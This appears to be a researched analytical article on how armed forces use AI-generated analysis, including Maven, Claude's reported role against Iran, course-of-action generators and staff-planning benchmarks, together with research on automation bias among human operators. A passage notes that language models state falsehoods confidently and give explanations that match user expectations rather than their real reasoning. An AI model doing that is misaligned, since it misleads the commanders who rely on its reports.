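# Military reliance on AI-generated analysis and the risk of misreading an adversary

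## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence reports, propose targets, draft plans and play opponents in exercises. Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that this focus has overshadowed programs that advise human decision-makers, which may have more influence on war. One worry is that these programs make strategies more likely to fail by wrongly predicting how an enemy government, army or population will behave. The worry reached a general readership in November 2026, when O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* discussed American leaders' faith in automated systems alongside their failure to win the war with Iran.

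In an invented case, a government wants a neighbouring state to withdraw its troops from a disputed island. Its military staff asks an AI system how many weeks of air strikes will make the neighbour's leaders concede. The system's answer is six weeks, with a probability of 80 per cent and several paragraphs of reasons. The staff sets aside munitions for eight weeks, books tanker aircraft for the same period and tells ministers to expect talks by the autumn. By week six the strikes have destroyed nearly everything on the target list. The neighbour's leaders have not conceded, the bombing has made them more popular at home, and the munitions are running out.

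Blaming AI-generated analysis for a failure of this kind means accepting four premises:

1. Commanders base plans on AI-generated analysis, which covers any assessment, prediction or recommendation that a machine-learning system produces wholly or in part.
2. Commanders rely on that analysis more than its accuracy warrants.
3. The analysis is less accurate about what people will do than about things that someone can observe.
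4. Errors about people make strategies fail, and nobody catches them in time.

Each premise can be false while the others are true. The staff in the example might have treated "six weeks" as one opinion among several, so a bad forecast would have done little harm. Or it might have relied heavily on the forecast but scheduled a review for week three, with an alternative ready. Evidence for one premise also tends to be narrower than it looks. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. Maven is Palantir-built software that combines intelligence and manages targeting. The report is good evidence that commanders use AI-generated analysis, but it is no evidence that they asked the software how Iran's leaders would respond.

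### The comparison with unaided staffs

Commanders misjudged their enemies long before they had computers. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) recall King Croesus, who asked the oracles in the sixth century BCE whether to march against Persia. They answered that he would destroy a great empire, and he marched and destroyed his own. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, and investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Arquilla (2026) writes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic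 air power "failed yet again" in Iran, which makes Iran the latest in a series of failures that began without AI.

So the risk counts as new only if staffs that use AI do worse than staffs that do not. This can happen even if AI makes forecasts more accurate, as an invented example shows. Let *a* be the share of forecasts about the enemy that are right, and *r* the share of wrong forecasts whose damage the staff contains through reserves and fallback plans. The share of operations ruined by misreading the enemy is then (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*). A staff without AI that is right half the time and contains half its errors loses 25 operations in 100. If it adopts a system that is right 60 per cent of the time, but trusts the system enough to drop its reserves and fallback plans, it loses 40 in 100. If it keeps those precautions and still contains half its errors, it loses 20, fewer than without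 AI. A fair test therefore compares whole staffs with and without AI, and every piece of evidence on the four premises needs that comparison.

Direct comparisons of AI and human planners exist, but the one that has drawn attention did not measure how well either could predict an enemy's reaction. In a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI system and human planners each built courses of action, which are complete options for reaching an objective that a staff compares before a commander chooses one. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that the system needed less than a minute and that 97 per cent of its solutions were viable and tactically valid. The human planners took roughly 19 minutes and reached 48 per cent. However, a single vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, the trial lasted only two weeks, and one operator called the output an "80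 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The larger limit is that "viable" meant, in essence, that the plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the make-up of the force. The viability score does not show whether an enemy would react as the plan required.

### Levels of war and the steps of a plan

Military writers divide war into three levels. The tactical level concerns individual battles and strikes, such as an attempt to bring down one bridge. At the operational level, according to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), commanders plan, conduct and sustain campaigns and major operations that serve strategic objectives within a theatre. A staff at this level decides which bridges to attack, in what order and with whose aircraft. The strategic level concerns the objectives and the resources that nations commit to them. In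 the invented case, the objective is the withdrawal from the island, and the strategic question is whether losing bridges would bring it about.

The answer "six weeks" moves from an operational quantity, weeks of strikes, to a strategic result, a concession. That step depends entirely on what the neighbour's leaders value and fear, so it can be wrong even if every bomb hits its target. In *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, Marcus argues that strategy demands a broad understanding of the world and an ability to project beyond past data into new situations, and that generative AI is poor at both. His argument rests on the general character of the technology and needs measurements to back it. Probasco and colleagues add that some products mix support for operational and strategic decisions, so a leader may put a strategic question to a tool built for a tactical one.

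Staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the information that a decision requires. Officers each take a slice of it and pass their judgements upward. NATO arranges their work on a plan in seven steps:

1. Initiation: a higher authority issues a directive, and the staff studies the situation and the actors in it.
2. Mission analysis: the staff works out what it has to achieve, under which limits and on which assumptions.
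3. Development of courses of action: the staff drafts alternative options.
4. Analysis of courses of action: the staff tests and refines the options, often in a wargame, a structured simulation in which players make decisions and see the consequences.
5. Validation and comparison: the staff weighs the options and their risks against each other.
6. Decision: the commander chooses one.
7. Plan development: the staff turns the choice into a detailed operation plan.

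Planners make judgements about people from the first stage, initiation, when they assess each actor's motives and goals and identify the adversary's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. In mission analysis, they fill gaps in their knowledge with assumptions, including some about how others will react when NATO gets involved. A wargame runs in cycles of action, reaction and counter-action, so someone has to decide how the enemy reacts.

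NATO doctrine also covers assumptions that turn out to be false. An assumption has to be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue, and planners must check whether it creates a risk. If it proves false, they need a branch, an alternative line of action within the same phase of the operation. The doctrine states that "no planning process can accurately predict the results of activity". Under these rules, the invented staff would have treated "six weeks" as an assumption and planned a branch in case it was wrong. Their mistake was to record it as a finding. Human staffs can make the same mistake with a colleague's estimate, and whether they make it more often with a machine's is a question about over-reliance.

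### The software

A decision support system is software that analyses information and suggests judgements or actions to a human decision-maker. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that these systems do not make decisions but often significantly influence the people who do. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn against reading too much into the word "support", because a tool can also reduce the role of human judgement.

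Armed forces have had such systems for decades. The older ones follow rules that a programmer wrote. For example, a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same output for the same input, and an officer can redo the calculation by hand.

Machine learning replaces the written rules with patterns that a computer extracts from data. In the most common form, developers collect many examples with known answers, such as aerial photographs in which someone has marked the flooded buildings. The program guesses the answer for each example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the program's internal numbers, or parameters, to reduce it, and the cycle repeats many times. The finished model can then label new photographs, but its reliability depends on how closely they resemble the training examples. Probasco and colleagues, who give the flood example,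 note that a model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work on Russian or German landscapes. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. War changes habits too, and an enemy who knows what the analysts expect has a reason to change them deliberately.

Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions and write in ordinary language. Developers now advertise systems that use them to analyse battlefield data and act on it, as Probasco, Burtell and colleagues note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*. In August 2026 the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to its AI platform for its workforce, according to Richards and Arrington. Language models appeal to staff officers because they can take the question about the six weeks and reply in the style of a competent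 briefing, whereas an image classifier accepts only images. Probasco and colleagues caution that these models can produce false statements in a confident tone and give reasons that match what the user expects instead of the process that produced the answer. Experiments have found that such explanations make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, which adds to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's bad advice. The several paragraphs of reasons under "six weeks" might therefore raise the staff's confidence without making the number more reliable.

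### Four kinds of output

An ICRC report on decision support sorts the output of these systems into descriptive analyses, predictions and prescriptive courses of action. Separating descriptions of objects from descriptions of people is useful because mistakes about each are discovered in different ways. The four resulting kinds of output describe what is there, identify who someone is, predict what people will do, and recommend what to do about it.

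A claim about what is there concerns physical facts, such as what a ship is carrying. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and its writers had used AI, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Forces had begun preparing to act. *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation. People can check whether a cargo is aboard by going back to the original material, consulting another source or, in the end, opening the hold. The narrow margin is still a warning, because an error that somebody can check quickly does damage if nobody checks it.

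Claims about who someone is are harder to settle. Suppose software infers from a man's phone contacts and movements that he belongs to an armed group. A second camera will confirm where he is, but not whether he belongs to the group. Informants or captured documents might settle that, but they take time, and a strike may kill the man and destroy the evidence.

Systems such as Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, recommend what to do. Richards and Arrington describe it as continuously scanning intelligence and operational systems and turning the results into options for commanders within seconds, while people still choose the targets. Any such option rests on other claims. A proposal to bomb a depot, for example, assumes that the depot exists, that it belongs to the enemy, and that its loss will change what the enemy does. A staff can quickly verify that the depot exists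 and then approve the strike without checking the other two assumptions.

Forecasts of what people will do are hard to check for several reasons, and the invented case illustrates most of them. Nobody can test "six weeks" until the six weeks are over, and by then the staff has used the munitions. Even then, if the leaders have not given way, an officer who believed the forecast can argue that they are about to, or that the strikes were too light. The forecast also came with a probability of 80 per cent, and well-judged forecasts at that level still fail about one time in five, so a single failure proves little about the forecaster. Checking whether events forecast at 80 per cent happen about 80 per cent of the time, a property called calibration, requires a long run of similar forecasts and their outcomes.

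Weather forecasters have such a run, and Probasco and colleagues use them as the favourable case. Even with dense measurements and well-understood physical laws, forecasters can predict reliably only about a week ahead. Analysts of war have far less to work with, because they can observe opinions and intentions only indirectly, through words and actions, and the known instances of an event such as an uprising number in the hundreds at most. Some uncertainty would remain however much data they had. After enough tosses of a fair coin, an observer knows that heads comes up half the time but still cannot predict the next toss. An opponent in war, like one in rock, paper, scissors, also chooses based on what they expect the other side to do. Computer models of combat have long shown the same divide between physics and human behaviour. Engineers can test a prediction of how a shell fragments, but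 researchers have adequately validated few of the tactical or operational models that go beyond physics. Military staffs still use these models, partly because they help to structure a decision and challenge its assumptions.

The difference is one of degree. A forecast that an armoured column will cross a river tonight can be checked by morning, even though it concerns human behaviour. Forecasts are harder to check when they look further ahead and concern rarer events, and a government's decision to concede a war is both distant and rare. The same is true when a human analyst predicts that a government will concede in six weeks. AI changes the risk if it leads planners to use more such forecasts, if its forecasts are worse than the analyst's, or if officers question them less.

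## Where AI analysis enters a military plan

Commanders base plans on AI-generated analysis, and the public evidence is strongest for its use in selecting and striking targets. Evidence that they use AI to assess courses of action and enemy reactions comes mostly from prototypes, demonstrations and short press reports.

Many people work on an American plan for air strikes before it becomes an order. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* describes the sequence, which Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reproduces. A commander asks for options. Intelligence officers build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a no-strike list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences of the strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, which the operations staff uses to write orders for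 the flying units. In the invented case of the disputed island, suppose the commander wants options for destroying the mobile missile launchers that protect the neighbour's troops.

### From sensors to a list of targets

The Maven Smart System puts much of this work on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The project began with drone video, because cameras recorded far more than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

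To find the launchers, the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and video for objects of interest. An analyst then sees a map and live video in which a yellow box marks each possible launcher, and confirms or rejects each label. Much of the gain comes from assembling the data, which Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said used to take up 97 per cent of analysts' time.

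Labels can be wrong, but an analyst can often catch a bad one by looking at the picture inside the box. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers who used Maven noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it.

Next, the system helps rank what it has found. Klare reports that commanders can request target lists by type, such as radar stations. For each launcher, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. These are physical quantities, but the order of the target list depends on what the strikes are for. If the commander believes that losing launchers will make the neighbour's leaders negotiate, launchers go to the top. Software can apply that belief to thousands of objects within seconds, even if nobody has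 tested it.

### What a language model adds

Much of a staff's work is reading and writing. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, conclude that these models are directly useful to armed forces because they can summarise and generate text. The island staff could give a model 200 reports on the neighbour's air defences and ask which of them mention launchers moving at night. The model would produce a paragraph that an officer could read in a minute, but the officer could not tell from it what the model had left out.

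In Maven, a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform connects language models to the rest of the system. Users can query uploaded documents, build assistants for particular tasks, and create new functions without writing code. Al-Monitor (2026) notes that typing requests in ordinary language has opened Maven to a far wider range of users. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which used to oversee part of the programme, credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

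Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language functions when the war with Iran began in February 2026, but accounts of its role differ. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on. Maven could combine data and assess damage before large language models existed, and Claude appears to coordinate the other modules rather than recommend targets itself. For example, an officer might ask for all launchers within range of a certain airbase, and Claude would pass the request to the modules that hold detections and aircraft data, then put their results into sentences. If that is all it did, its mistakes would mostly be bad queries and garbled summaries.

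The *Wall Street Journal* reported a broader range of uses, writing that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, places the target identification and simulations in the lead-up to the strikes.

The two accounts are compatible on targeting, since an officer who uses Claude to retrieve another model's detections is still using it to identify targets. They are harder to reconcile on intelligence assessments, which often include a judgement of what an enemy intends. A model that drafts such an assessment does more than pass requests between modules. Defense One's description is partly an inference from how Maven is built, and the *Journal*'s phrase is too brief to show whether "assessments" meant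 summaries of radar sites or judgements of how much punishment Iran's leaders would bear.

Claude's place in the system was already in doubt. Anthropic had refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of the model, which would have removed its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hours before the strikes, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models on classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear whose models, if any, Maven would use.

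### Drafting and scoring courses of action

Destroying launchers is only part of a plan. The staff still has to choose between, say, a long air campaign and a landing on the island, and programs called course-of-action generators draft such options. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe one that they built at the US Army Research Laboratory around GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. It works in five steps:

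1. An officer enters the mission, the terrain, and the type and position of every friendly and enemy unit.
2. The program adds excerpts from military doctrine and instructions on the form of the answer.
3. The language model returns a named plan, a summary of its strategy and one command for each friendly unit. The command is either to move to a point, fighting whatever the unit meets, or to attack a particular enemy unit.
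4. The officer views the plan on a map and asks for changes in ordinary language.
5. A simulator plays out the approved plan several times and reports a score and the losses on both sides.

The simulator was a modified version of the computer game *StarCraft II*, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river and destroy 17 enemy ones. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. Goecks and Waytowich ran each version of the program 50 times. The best version's average score was 3.4 per cent below that of a human expert. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the expert, possibly because it gave each unit a single order at the start, whereas the expert could redirect units throughout the battle.

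Doing well in this test did not require understanding the enemy. The enemy's ground units drove to fixed defensive positions and fired at whatever came within range, and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. The score therefore measures skill at arranging forces against an opponent that never changes its plan. Goecks and Waytowich leave a simulated enemy with its own intentions and strategies to future work.

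An older American programme, Deep Green, gave the enemy's possible actions a larger role. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it in the late 2000s. A commander would sketch a plan on a digital map, and a simulator named Blitzkrieg would combine the sketch with the enemy's options to generate many possible futures. A module named Crystal Ball would compare incoming reports with those futures and estimate which one was coming true. The design still depended on a sensible list of enemy options.

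Recent trials have stressed speed. In an Air Force experiment called DASH-2, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The tools were about 400 times faster per plan, but not all of their plans would have worked, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. In DASH-3, the trial at Nellis, AI outdid human planners on viability. However, the U.S. Air Force reports that the AI score of 97 per cent is for the best machine solutions, so the trial compared the best machine performance with ordinary human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team for the programme, said the team saw no invented facts in the output, but planning algorithms in other recent Air Force tests had made subtle errors, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

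*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the step before a staff drafts options. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each a packet of ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the briefs the models had to write. The best model met 62 per cent of the requirements. Across models, briefs supplied 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that combined several facts, and 33 per cent of those the model had to infer. The models were good at listing the limits on an operation (72 per cent) and poor at naming the information a commander would need before deciding (31 per cent).

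One of the crises was an American operation to protect civilians in Cuba. One requirement was to explain how protecting them would weaken the Cuban regime's main source of strength. A brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's vulnerabilities in one section and called for releasing evidence of killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime's control. The missing explanation is like the one needed to link six weeks of strikes to a concession, since both connect an action to its effect on an opponent.

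About 60 per cent of the missed points were omissions, which are hard to spot in a fluent brief. Each brief also contained three to five errors that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, each of which would take a planning team a week or more to write, so the results do not show that a human staff would do better. A language model graded the briefs, although it agreed with the majority of four trained planners on 78 per cent of verdicts. The requirements that called for inference also covered much more than the enemy's behaviour, so the 33 per cent figure does not measure skill at predicting opponents.

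### The enemy's reply

In a wargame, software can take over deciding how the enemy reacts. A simulation program takes in the plan, the forces on both sides and a rule or model for the enemy's conduct. It then computes a sequence of moves and shows the staff what ground each side holds and what losses it has taken. The rule or model for the enemy can determine the result. For example, if the program always sends the enemy's ships back to port after the first strikes, any plan that needs a sea clear of enemy ships will look good.

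NATO has started to automate this work. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that NATO staff tested functions in the alliance's version of Maven that "automated scripting and opposition forces responses" during an exercise in 2026. Scripting means writing the events that players face. The announcement does not explain how the software chose the responses or whether specialists on the adversary found them realistic. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that the head of NATO's Maven team also led an AI wargaming experiment at Oxford Brookes University in November 2026.

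The *Journal*'s phrase "simulating battle scenarios" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean estimating either how many aircraft would get past Iranian radar or how Iran's government would retaliate. Only the second would bear directly on the risk of misreading an adversary.

### Orders and damage reports

Once the commander has chosen, the staff turns the choice into instructions. Maven already does part of this for Army artillery. After a person approves a target, the system sends the units concerned the target data and the order to fire. Air strikes take longer, because American planners work on a 72-hour cycle to produce each day's air tasking order, which gives every aircraft its mission, timing, call sign, radio frequencies and refuelling arrangements. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) examines where AI could help in this cycle.

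| Stage | Work of the staff | Possible role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | Translate strategic guidance into direction for the air campaign | Left out of the study as mainly strategic planning |
| Target development | Nominate targets and put them in order of priority | Replace separate spreadsheets and slides with one shared database |
| Choice of weapons | Decide what each target requires | Gather the information, while experienced people make the judgement |
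| Allocation | Assign aircraft to missions and put them in sequence | Draft the schedule with methods that parcel companies use |
| Production of the order | Write out the details for every flight | Generate the documents for people to review |
| Assessment | Establish what the strikes achieved | Speed up the sorting of damage and mission reports, which Maven already supports |

Most of this is a proposal. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no Air Force tool in public sources that appears to manage the whole cycle, and individual units keep much of the necessary data in their own spreadsheets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect AI to help most with sorting and scheduling, where a planner can check the result against known numbers of aircraft, weapons and tankers.

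After the strikes on the launchers, the system helps analysts compare new images and mission reports with the target files and shows which launchers were destroyed. Those that survived go back on the list. The strikes were meant to make the neighbour's leaders withdraw their troops, but the comparison doesn't show whether they are any closer to doing so.

### How far the software has spread

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that in the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 Iraq war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date this result to 2022, while CSIS dates it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. The saving in labour is striking, even allowing for the difference between an exercise and a war. Not all of it comes from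 machine learning, because Maven also gave soldiers direct access to satellite data and replaced manual approvals with digital ones. The comparison covers only finding and hitting targets. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target, which would give each member of a 20-person team 72 seconds per decision if they shared the work equally.

The corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By early 2026 every US combatant command, a headquarters that directs American operations in a region or a field such as transport, had Maven licences. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers a later total of roughly 80,000 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the Pentagon's deputy secretary directed that Maven become a program of record, giving it a lasting place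 in the budget. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October.

NATO's operational headquarters committed to Maven in April 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The alliance's version reached full technical operational capability, meaning it met the headquarters' requirements, on 22 June 2026, though the Joint Warfare Centre's notice is dated August. NATO's security board separately cleared it to run on the alliance's classified network. The software works with language models from the French company Mistral and the American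 company Meta. Staff built more than 50 applications for it during 2025, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

Licences and declarations of capability don't show how much weight a commander gives to the output. NATO's Maven has more than 10,000 users, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, but an officer who opens it to look at a map counts as a user just as much as one who lets it rank every target. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the programme, told Forces News that a "frozen middle" of officers would rather stick with PowerPoint, although he thinks generals and admirals support the change. In parts of NATO, then, the obstacle is too little use of the software.

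Other armed forces have adopted or built similar tools. *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that the French Army developed Berthier, a language model for staff officers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with tactical and strategic systems. They find that such systems combine intelligence from many sources and usually support decisions about targets. China's strategic systems would matter most for the risk of misreading an adversary, but experiments do not show that Chinese commanders rely on them.

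### Targeting and strategy in the public record

American officials speak openly about AI in targeting. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds, and the Pentagon has publicly demonstrated the targeting screens. The record on strategy is mostly statements about what software could do, such as Batir's remark about interpreting an adversary's intent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a possible system that would alert a combatant commander to unusual adversary behaviour and suggest ways to deter it. NDTV reports that Palantir has demonstrated a chatbot that helps analysts generate possible battlefield plans. None of these examples shows a commander relying on a machine's forecast of when an enemy government would give way.

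Commanders may seldom ask for such forecasts, or they may ask in settings that leave no public trace. Governments guard strategic deliberations closely, and an officer with a chatbot on a classified network can ask for a forecast in a single line. The public evidence is too thin to favour either explanation. The first premise is therefore well supported for targeting but plausible and undocumented for strategy.

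AI can still affect a strategy when nobody asks it a strategic question. Defense One draws on Joshi to argue that using Maven puts tactics ahead of strategy, achieving operational excellence without a causal mechanism linking the targets to the aims of the war. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of fighting against Iran. A staff working at that pace can also act on a mistaken idea of the enemy much faster than before, while its damage reports show steady progress.

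## When officers trust machine advice too much

The second premise is that commanders rely on AI-generated analysis more than its accuracy warrants. To show this, researchers must know how often the advice is right in a given situation and how well the same person would do without it. Heavy use alone is not enough, because an officer who approves every target a system proposes is acting sensibly if the system is almost always right and the officer has no better source. Psychologists were measuring over-reliance in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and a recent experiment tested future army officers on a military task.

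### Automation bias and what resembles it

Automation bias is a person's over-reliance on a machine. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, divides it into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary information. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In the invented case of the disputed island, an analyst is looking for missile launchers on drone video. The software draws a yellow box around a fuel lorry, and the analyst makes an error of commission by confirming it as a launcher, although its fuel tank is plainly visible. Overlooking a real launcher that the software had not marked would be an error of omission. Omissions are especially hard for a commander to spot. Shaw, in *Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making*, imagines an analyst who reports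 "No Activity" because the software found none in thousands of hours of footage. A commander cannot tell from that report that no person watched the footage.

The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgement. An analyst who has seen the software mistake several lorries for launchers may start to dismiss its correct labels too.

Relying heavily on a machine can be good practice when its record justifies it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than even an elite pilot, and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

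Errors made in haste can also look like automation bias. At the pace US Army leaders hope to reach, an officer would have little more than a minute for each targeting decision. An officer who approves a bad target in that time may have had no chance to check it, and might have approved it just as readily on a colleague's word. Experimenters can separate the two causes by giving people the same amount of time with and without a machine's advice, or by attributing the same advice to a machine in some trials and to a human in others.

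Fear of blame may also lead commanders to follow machine advice. Shaw argues, without data, that a commander who overrides a system and fails may be accused of ignoring intelligence, while one who follows it can say that the system indicated a valid target. A commander who fears blame might therefore follow advice he privately doubts. The effect on the plan is the same as if he trusted the advice, but teaching him about the machine's weaknesses would not change his behaviour.

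### Why average accuracy can mislead

A machine can be more accurate than an officer on average and still make the officer's decisions worse where they matter most. Suppose an officer judges correctly 70 per cent of the time in every kind of case. A machine is right 90 per cent of the time in familiar cases and 40 per cent of the time in new ones, and one case in ten is new. An officer who always follows the machine will be right 85 per cent of the time overall (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4), but accuracy in new cases will fall from 70 per cent to 40.

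Now suppose that each new case matters ten times as much as a familiar one, perhaps because new cases arise when the enemy changes tactics. In every 100 cases, the 90 familiar ones are worth 90 points in total and the ten new ones are worth 100. The officer who always follows the machine earns 81 points on the familiar cases and 40 on the new ones, for a total of 121 out of 190, or about 64 per cent. This is lower than the score from ignoring the machine.

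| What the officer does | Share of cases right | Score when new cases count ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the machine | 70% | 70% |
| Always follows the machine | 85% | 64% |
| Follows it in familiar cases only | 88% | 79% |

Always following the machine is better than ignoring it if a new case matters less than six times as much as a familiar one. Above that threshold, ignoring it is better.

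The best policy is to follow the machine only in familiar cases, but this requires the officer to recognise new ones. An officer who recognises only half of the new cases, and follows the machine the rest of the time, scores about 72 per cent on the weighted measure, which is barely better than working alone. Suppliers are most likely to quote the machine's average accuracy, which does not show how much the result depends on the officer recognising new cases.

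### Simulated cockpits

The early experiments found much the same pattern. In the one Skitka describes, 80 students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map, they had to press the correct button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

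Across 100 events, the aid failed to prompt students six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although they could have caught each error by glancing at the gauges or map.

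The abstract of Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) states that unaided participants out-performed those with an automated aid, which was true of the events the aid failed to announce. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students did better, averaging 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. The experiment therefore supports both sides of the argument about automation, since the aid improved the total but caused errors that unaided people rarely made. The aided students' average was also close to the aid's own 88 correct out of 100, so they added almost nothing to its accuracy.

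On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility for the task still made more errors, so a person can stop checking a machine without overrating it.

Professional pilots showed the same gap between opinion and behaviour. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine in response to the message. Afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

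In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that the pairs made as many errors of both kinds. One explanation is that people put in less effort when they share a task. A second signature may therefore not be the independent check that some procedures assume it is.

These studies are more than 25 years old and used simple alarms as aids. They show that automation bias occurs under controlled conditions, but not how common it is among soldiers who use current software.

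### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment that used a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

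In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The adviser was randomly described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in training. Whether the advice was right also varied at random. Because the wording was otherwise identical, the experiment could separate trust in machines from trust in advice generally.

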